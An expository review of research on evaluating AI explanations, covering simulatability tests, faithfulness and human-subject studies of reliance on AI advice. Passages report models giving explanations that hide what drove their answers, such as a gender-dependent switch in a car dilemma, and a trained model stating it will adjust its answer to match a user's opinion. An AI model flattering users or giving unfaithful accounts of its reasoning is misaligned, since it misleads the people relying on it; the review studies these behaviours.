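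Explanations helped weak predictors more than strong ones. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash, tested on fewer pairs, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after dividing each gain by the room for improvement, which gives normalised gains of 34% and 23%. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor, and a stronger predictor might have produced lower scores for all 18 models.

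Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a change too often. Without explanations, they predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation might do that by revealing what influences the model's answers, but any text that encouraged a predictor to repeat the first answer would have a similar effect. Two easy controls, a placebic explanation and a rule that always repeats the model's first answer, would help separate these possibilities.

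#### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues ran a different, demanding control in which they replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They used only the three best models in each family.

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
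| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation improved prediction more than another model's did, and the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having joined less than three years earlier, and Claude on her low pay in an entry-level job despite a degree. In the related question, she had a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

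The researchers see the advantage of a model's own explanations over borrowed ones as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But borrowed explanations improved prediction 88% to 95% as much, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone might give a particular answer.

### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so the explanation may not have caused their mistakes. Some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict, and the explanation failed to help.

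To measure how often explanations mislead, a tester would count the cases that predictors got right without the explanation and wrong with it. The tester would also count switches from wrong to right, because a predictor that guesses twice will sometimes change its answer by chance.

The model being explained can be inconsistent too. Each model in the study answered each question once, so a surprising answer may have been a fluke. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly and found that a predictor that always predicted the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so inconsistency explains some of the errors but not most.

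In one road dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people outside the car. With the genders swapped, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

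GPT-5.2's explanation would not lead a reader to expect this switch. If the switch is repeatable, the explanation left out the most important fact. With only one answer to each version, the example doesn't yet prove a stable preference, but it is a good reason to run both versions many times.

In the breast cancer questions, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. This was the largest increase the researchers highlighted, and they suggest that models have trouble putting some technical considerations into words. Gender and race did not account for most of the misleading cases. In the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age made a highly misleading explanation no more likely than usual.

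Models' stated confidence gave some indication of how much their explanations would help. Across all 18 models, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. Confidence was a worse guide to the answers themselves, since high-confidence answers were correct less often than low-confidence ones (57% against 68%).

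### How the choice of related inputs decides the result

An explanation's score depends heavily on the follow-up questions, as the invented lender shows. The refused applicant had a debt of 20 and scored 28, but needed 30. Suppose a tester creates five similar applicants with debts of 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15. Their scores run from 28.5 to 30.5, so the lender refuses three and approves two. The tester also creates five who differ from the original applicant only in having longer employment histories, and the lender refuses them all.

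A predictor without an explanation might just repeat the refusal each time. With an explanation, it follows whatever the letter implies.

| Explanation | Correct when debt varies | Correct when employment varies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Paying off 4 of debt would bring approval" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Ten more years of age would bring approval" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Your employment history is short" | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

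When only debt varies, the sentence about debt scores a perfect 1, while the true sentence about age and the false one about employment both score 0. When only employment varies, the false sentence makes every prediction worse, but its normalised score is undefined because the baseline was already perfect. A tester could therefore make any of these explanations look good or bad by choosing which applicants to test.

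Mayne and colleagues limited their own choice of related inputs by drawing them from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They also balanced the sets so that, for example, each contained both patients with heart disease and patients without it. Balancing the sets does not guarantee that the model's answers vary. The smallest Qwen model gave nearly the same answer to every input, so its answers were easy to predict and an explanation could do little to improve the predictions.

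An explanation also improves prediction less when the new case is less like the one explained. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the gain shrank steadily as the researchers allowed records to differ in up to one, three or five features. Questions about distant cases can also test the wrong thing. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the first answer would include.

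Of their more general follow-up questions, Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor could not succeed just by giving its own answer. This makes the predictor rely more on the explanation, but the results describe surprising behaviour and may not apply to ordinary questions.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

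A language model asked to predict another model's answers may instead solve the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as a person's profession or the emotion in a comment. The language model usually saw examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new texts. The classifier misclassified half of the new texts.

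One condition gave the predictor only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no examples or explanations. The predictor still matched the classifier's decisions more than 70% of the time on several datasets. A predictor that always gave the right answer would have matched them only 50% of the time, because the classifier was right in half the cases.

Suppose the predictor matches a share c of the classifier's correct answers and a share e of its errors. Then

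0.5 × c + 0.5 × e = .70

Even if c is 1, e is .40, so the predictor must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, and more if it missed any of the correct answers. For example, if c is .80, e is .60. The predictor knew nothing about the classifier, so it presumably matched the errors by making many of the same mistakes itself. Some texts may be ambiguous enough to mislead both models, or the dataset's label may be wrong.

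Adding explanations produced small gains for three of the four predictors and none for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. On film reviews, the predictors almost always gave the review's correct label in every condition, so they still failed to predict the classifier's errors.

An unhelpful explanation could score as well as a sensible one. One method of reading the classifier's internals linked the category "dentist" to teeth and dentistry, while another listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods scored .712 on the set of medical professions. The predictor generally scored lower when it was explicitly told to imitate the classifier.

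The experiment could not distinguish between two possible reasons for these results. The explanations may have contained little new information, or the predictors may not have used them because it was easier to solve the task directly. Either way, a small improvement in a model's predictions is weak evidence that an explanation would be useless to a person.

#### Why hiding the category names creates another problem

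An earlier version of the test replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0" to try to stop predictors from solving the task with general knowledge. A predictor that doesn't know which label means "surgeon" has to learn from the examples and explanations.

But the quickest thing to learn is what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation designed to reveal nothing about how the classifier decides. It only linked each hidden label to the real category name, so for a surgeon's biography it would associate "Class_0" with "surgeon". It still beat every genuine method, because a predictor that knows what the labels mean can go back to solving the task. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully fix the problem, since words such as "scalpel" and "operation" would also give the category away.

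The researchers recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline whenever a test hides the names. If a genuine method can't beat it, the method's score may come from leaked labels. They also recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors. If 80% of the test cases were errors, a predictor that always gave the true label would score only .20, so a high score would be harder to get without knowing something about the classifier. They also advise choosing new or difficult tasks, using several capable predictors and reporting each separately, and repeating the test enough to get stable estimates.

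Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, and language models have probably seen the datasets in training. More capable predictors might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve more of the tasks unaided.

### People and models as predictors

Model predictors cost little to run, but they can badly overstate how much explanations improve people's predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and models yes-or-no questions like those in the Casablanca example. The 28 human participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

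Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% after they saw the explanations, or about 15 more correct answers in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. Chance alone could easily produce the gain in accuracy, so people clearly became more confident, but the explanations may not have made them better at predicting. The study had no group with placebic explanations, and people saw the explanations on their second attempt, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having already thought about the question.

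When two language models did a similar task on a larger set of explanations, the weaker model improved by about 31 points and the stronger one by about 15. The models could decline to guess when they thought the answer did not follow, so part of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% that coin-flipping would give on yes-or-no questions.

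Participants' comments show how an explanation can backfire. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer. People did better when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question.

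The kind of follow-up question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the new question only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the original question.

#### Which type of explanation helps most?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions with self-explanations by turning both into sentences. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

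| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution's evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attribution scores for single words did not improve prediction here, while whole sentences improved it a lot. The fluent rewriting seems to have added nothing, which fits the earlier study's finding that plausibility and prediction were only weakly linked.

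The success of step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted more cautiously, because the reasoning can improve predictions by supplying facts that any careful reader could find in the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", only a Western one. This practically answered the follow-up question of when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5 mini correctly changed its prediction from a date to no answer.

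Other studies did not find that reasoning is best. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning and later justifications. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users were more helpful than their reasoning, which was about five times as long. Which type of explanation helps most probably depends on the task and on how much text the predictor has to search.

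### Training models to score well

If predictors can score explanations automatically, developers can train models to raise the score. Whenever the predictor guessed wrong, Hase and Potts had the model rewrite its reasoning until the predictor guessed right, with up to ten attempts. They then trained the model to produce reasoning like the successful versions and avoid reasoning like the failures.

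This worked well for planted hints. In one dataset, the share of influential hints that a reader could detect from the model's reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms. In another, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's doughnut and suggested that it was not. The trained model first reasoned that most people would find it wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Before training, its reasoning did not mention the user's opinion as an influence.

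The gains on more general questions were small, and on two of the four main datasets they came from training that made the model's answers easier to predict, not from better reasoning. A predictor given the answers but not the reasoning improved too. A model that answered "yes" to everything, for example, would be perfectly predictable without explaining anything. This is another reason to measure the baseline again after training.

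Training on planted hints also did not help with general questions, or vice versa. So a high score on one kind of question after training is poor evidence about the other kind.

### Does predictive value amount to faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should reveal a model's criteria, and that someone who knows those criteria should predict the model's behavior better. Researchers can check such predictions, even though they can't directly observe the true reasons for a language model's answer. The approach also has precedent in methods such as SHAP, which explain complicated models by approximating their outputs. Self-explanations improve prediction slightly more than explanations from other models do, which supports the argument because it suggests that self-explanations contain something specific to the model.

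However, an explanation's faithfulness neither guarantees better prediction nor follows from it. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no human reader could use it to predict anything. The sentence about age in the lender's letter is also true, but it scored 0 because none of the test applicants differed in age.

An explanation can also improve predictions without being faithful. Explanations borrowed from models with no access to the workings of the model being explained still delivered about nine-tenths of the benefit. In the study of short passages, Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at predicting Llama by 24.0 points and its accuracy at predicting the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to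 Llama. They do not treat better prediction as proof that an explanation is faithful.

Correlated features can also make a false explanation look correct. Suppose the lender's older applicants tend to have longer employment histories. The formula gives points for age and ignores employment, but the false letter about employment would now help people predict decisions about real applicants, because those with long histories would usually be older and score higher. Only a comparison in which employment changes and age does not would show that the letter is false. Testing on real records is more realistic than testing on invented ones, but it can miss this kind of error.

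A predictive gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation helps that predictor on inputs like those tested. It is weaker evidence that the stated reasons caused the answer, though it is more convincing if the explanation improves prediction more than borrowed and placebic ones do. The same comparison, run with and without a tool, can show that the tool adds nothing, as it did for the activation-reading tools in the CHIVE study.

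Failed predictions can help identify unfaithful explanations, but finding the cause requires a further test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and mentioned neither race nor marital status. It gave the opposite answer for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education. All five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Finding out whether race or marital status mattered requires a counterfactual check that changes each one separately.

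## Testing what people can do with the explanation

Researchers have to give an explanation to people and measure what they do with it to learn whether it helps someone such as a loan officer or a trainee. The three main study designs answer different questions.

| Design | What people do | What it measures | Who it suits at the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, then test | Study cases with explanations, then handle new cases without help | What they learned | Trainees who will later work without the AI |
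| Prediction | Say what the AI will decide | Whether they can anticipate the AI | Auditors checking how the formula treats applicants |
| Staged decision | Decide alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing the explanation | What the explanation adds to the answer | Officers who will always have the AI's advice |

The wrong test design can give a misleading answer. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance while using an AI systematically overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own. A lender that tested its trainees while they were using the AI could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

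### Practising with explanations, then working without them

The retirement and chess experiments both used this design, and they show how much scoring, time limits and pay matter. In the retirement experiment, Shymanski and colleagues allowed 7.5 minutes each for the ten practice scenarios and the ten test scenarios, or 45 seconds per scenario. They scored answers by the size of the error. If the best filing age is 70, someone who chooses 69 has understood more than someone who chooses 62. This method gives them errors of one year and eight years, while right-or-wrong scoring would mark both answers wrong.

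But a few very wrong answers can dominate an average. If nine people are off by one year and a tenth is off by eight, the average error is 1.7 years, which describes none of them. Researchers can limit this by capping each error or also reporting the median.

A time limit should resemble the one people face on the job. If reading time counts against the limit, a long explanation leaves less time for the cases. With no limit, people may study an explanation they would skip at work.

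Bonus rules can unintentionally discourage effort. In a pilot of the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for test puzzles solved without a mistake, so people who had made one had no reason to think carefully about the rest of the puzzle. The researchers then changed the rule so that each mistake cost 20% of the puzzle's bonus.

The same design can test whether people have learned how a model behaves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students study 16 examples of a model's decisions and predict its decisions on new cases. The students then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Three precautions made this a fair test:

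- The explained examples were different from the test cases, because some explanations reveal the model's output.
- The test cases were balanced between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, so that knowing the true answers was not enough.
- Students had to answer every question, so a method could not look good by helping with only a few easy cases.

Hase and Bansal also ran a test in which students saw an explanation of one case and predicted the model's decision on an edited version of it. They collected over 2,100 answers from 32 students on five explanation methods, including LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near a single input with a weighted sum. Across both tests, LIME raised students' accuracy on income records by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20), but no method clearly helped with film reviews. A method based on similar past cases raised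 accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points.

Only those two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no method helped. Students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped with edited cases.

### Predicting decisions from partly wrong explanations

In their experiment with highlighted curves, Baer and colleagues used the prediction design to test how accurate an explanation has to be before people can use it. They generated randomly wandering curves of 200 points, then added a peak or a valley 30 points wide to each. The simulated AI called curves with an added peak Class A and those with an added valley Class B. Because the random wandering also produced bumps of similar size, people needed the highlighting to know which bump mattered. Even perfect highlighting didn't reveal the class, since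 it marked only the location.

The researchers made explanations less correct by sliding the highlighting sideways. At 70% correctness, for example, it covered about 21 of the 30 important points and 9 irrelevant ones beside them. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness throughout. They predicted the AI's decision on 20 training curves, learning the right answer after each, and then on 20 test curves without feedback. The highlighting stayed on during the test, so the experiment measured how well people could use visible explanations after some training.

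| Highlighting in the right place | People | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% than with perfect highlighting, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both drops were statistically significant and larger than the 10 points, or two more errors in 20 trials, that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

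The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data are compatible with either a serious loss or no loss. This is a problem for developers, because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

Accuracy with explanations at 55% was only 1.9 points lower than with explanations at 70%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold between 70% and 100%. But people at 70% were already close to guessing. A 10-point drop would have taken them to 44.4%, worse than chance, so the test had little chance of finding one. The result doesn't show that explanations can deteriorate from 70% to 55% without harm on a task where people start with higher scores.

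The averages also conceal two quite different groups of people. With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which a guesser would manage less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation would have been

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points, only slightly less than it was in those two groups. Poor highlighting seems to have stopped almost everyone from learning the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse at applying it.

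#### Good predictions with the wrong rule

After the test, people described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect highlighting, 12 correctly mentioned peaks or valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 named no pattern. Almost half of this group could predict the AI well but couldn't say what it was doing.

They may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without being able to describe it, since an abstract curve is hard to put into words. Baer and colleagues can't distinguish this from a real misunderstanding. Either way, an auditor who has to write down how a model works needs a test that requires people to state the rule as well as make predictions.

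#### When ratings tracked accuracy

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues. With perfect highlighting, people who predicted better tended to give higher ratings (correlations of .28 to .43). At the other three levels, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even with perfect highlighting, the link appeared only among people who scored at least 80%, although each side of this comparison had fewer than 30 people.

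Ratings were informative only when the explanations were already correct, and a tester usually doesn't know whether they are. At 55% correctness, hardly anyone could predict the AI, but 37% of people still agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% at 100% correctness.

The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether the poor explanations were useless or drew people away from the right place. The AI also always followed the true rule, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. That is often not true in practice.

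### Does predicting the AI carry over to real decisions?

People rarely need to predict an AI's output as part of their work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with the decision task it was supposed to stand in for. Both tasks used the same 24 photographs of meals. In the prediction task, 183 people were told the fat content and predicted whether the AI would say it exceeded a certain percentage. In the decision task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's advice.

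The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four photographs of similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw both types, one in each half of the experiment.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
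| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction task results did not indicate that one type of explanation would be much better at exposing the AI's mistakes. Trust ratings also differed between the tasks, with people trusting the similar meals more in one and the ingredient lists more in the other. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient lists even though they did worse with them when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

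The researchers suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the AI's explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it and accept the AI's advice. They didn't test this directly, but the results of a small interview study are consistent with it. When 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention than they otherwise would. Testers who want to observe normal behaviour should therefore be careful about asking people to think aloud.

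*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion using apartment prices and a much larger sample, with 3,800 people across four experiments. Everyone saw the same price predictions, but the model appeared to use either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People first guessed what the model would predict and then, after seeing its prediction, estimated the price themselves.

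People found the model easiest to predict when they could see its formula and the formula used only two facts. But people who saw this formula didn't follow the model any more closely when doing so would have helped. People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out what was unusual, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment's details.

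A good score on a prediction test therefore shows that people can use an explanation when they have to, but not that they will otherwise use it or that it will improve their decisions. Baer and colleagues defend prediction as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation that fails in a simple, controlled test is unlikely to help in practice. That is reasonable for explanations of how an AI works but less convincing for explanations of the task, because a chess player can learn from a comment about forks without being able to predict what the chess program will recommend.

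### Revealing the explanation last

In a staged test, people make the real decision and researchers record their answer at each step. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers. The students first answered alone. They could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, or a heatmap from a specialised puzzle-solving model. Students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer and were paid at least 20.

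| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students' accuracy rose by almost 13 points when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence did not increase. The explanation then made them more confident (p = .010) but no more accurate (p = .96). Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute a gain of about 12 points to the answer and explanation together, even though all of it came before the explanation appeared.

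The study had only 27 students, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from the explanations. It also had no placebic explanation at the last stage, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time.

Staged tests have another weakness. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out that they can properly test an explanation's content only when the AI disagrees with the person's first choice, because otherwise there is little for the explanation to change. Cohen and colleagues planned for this by continuing each half of the experiment until a student had disagreed with the AI four times or finished eight puzzles.

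The other weakness is that deciding first can change how people treat the advice. In one of the apartment experiments, people estimated the price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. If officers at the lender normally see the AI's answer immediately, a staged test may make them look more careful than they are. Separate groups avoid this problem but require more people.

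Cohen and colleagues ran such a test with 100 students and harder puzzles. Accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding a paragraph, a heatmap or the AI's estimated probabilities to its answer made no significant difference.

### Two studies of fraud analysts

Students solving puzzles may behave differently from professionals doing their own work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, using real orders from an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each order a risk score, and analysts review the uncertain ones. The three analysts first saw only the order details, then the details and the score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation listing the six features that had most influenced the score. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or a similar method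 called TreeInterpreter.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and new orders, but made it more like the analysts' job:

- About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in reality, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or decline it.
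- Two extra conditions showed explanations with random features or irrelevant details, such as the last digits of an internet address.
- Each condition had 500 orders, up from 200 or 300.
- The main score was the money lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2024: accuracy | 2024: seconds | 2024: money lost |
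|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

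In 2021, the score seemed to make analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In 2024, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, though it didn't significantly reduce the money lost. Explanations didn't significantly improve any measure of correct decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order.

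The contrast between the studies depends partly on how the earlier one is read. The 2024 paper describes the 2021 accuracy gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. So neither study provides good evidence that explanations improved on the score alone. The score's effect on accuracy reversed more clearly, but several things changed between the studies, so we can't tell which caused the reversal.

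#### Why accuracy was the wrong score

Suppose the retailer receives 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which beats every row of the 2024 results. But the researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs about three times its value, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. They valued a correctly approved order at four times its price, because the customer is likely to return. Approving everything would therefore lose

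(15 × $300) / (85 × $400) ≈ 13%

of the possible value, which is worse than every row. Blocking an honest order costs only 0.8 times its value under the same assumptions, so mistakes in the two directions are far from equal. The score raised accuracy in 2024 mainly by reducing the cheaper kind of mistake, which is why it saved little money.

The time measure was also calculated by adding an assumed 600 seconds for each order sent to a senior colleague. Analysts sent 5.9% of orders to a senior colleague without the score and 2.2% with it, and this difference accounts for (0.059 − 0.022) × 600 ≈ 22 of the 28 seconds saved. A different penalty would have made the score look more or less helpful.

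#### Confidence without better decisions

Analysts said they were sure of their decision at least 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant explanations did not have this effect, so the analysts could apparently tell real explanations from meaningless ones. This fits the suggestion that experts' ratings are more informative than novices'. But the ratings were still a poor guide to results, because the explanations that reassured the analysts didn't help them.

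Only three analysts took part, although they were all the analysts available for this work. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the meaningless ones last. By then they may have learned to skip unhelpful explanations, which would make the meaningless ones look less disruptive than they were.

### When explanations do help

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it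 could spot the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers with it and chose the right exit more often. Solving a large maze alone is slow, but tracing a highlighted route is fairly quick.

The same route written out in words ("left, left, up, right") didn't help, even though it contained the same information. When the researchers instead turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them $0.50 rather than $0.01. An unpaid test could therefore miss a benefit that would appear in a job where mistakes are expensive.

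Explanations had an advantage in these mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, such as a line through a wall. A list of six features can't show a fraud analyst as clearly that a risk score is wrong. The analyst still has to examine the order and must read the list as well, which may be why the explanations in the 2024 study slowed analysts down without preventing mistakes.

Explanations also helped in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. They assigned 80 students to four groups of 20. The AI was right on 6 of the 10 questions.

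| Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% |
| Answer and estimated probabilities | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% |

Copying every answer would have scored 60%, so the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations must have done more than copy. The results may differ from those for the visual puzzles because readers can check a written argument directly against a written question, but have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. But the experiments also used different models, explanations and questions, so they can't isolate the cause. Students also rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest, so ratings agreed with performance this time.

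Sometimes people need help with the task more than they need an explanation of the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on a simplified version of matching papers to suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident but led to significantly worse decisions. In one example, SHAP did not highlight a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right document from the alternatives. The researchers then highlighted the passages most similar to the text people were trying to match. These highlights led to better decisions than the model's score alone, although they did not explain how the model had reached that score.

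## Testing whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones

If an AI is usually right, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often. To detect this, a tester has to count separately how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). An explanation that only persuades raises both rates, while one that helps people judge answers widens the gap between them. Measuring people's confidence can't replace these counts. In Cohen and colleagues' staged study, confidence rose after the explanation but accuracy did not, and in the electricity experiment even shuffled explanations may have raised confidence.

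### Enough wrong answers and the right readers

Suppose 25 people each judge eight answers, making 200 judgments. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, only 20 of those judgments concern wrong answers, and a false acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. If half the answers are wrong, 100 judgments concern wrong answers and the standard error falls to 5 points. Testers can get this balance without altering any answers by choosing problems that the AI is known to have got wrong.

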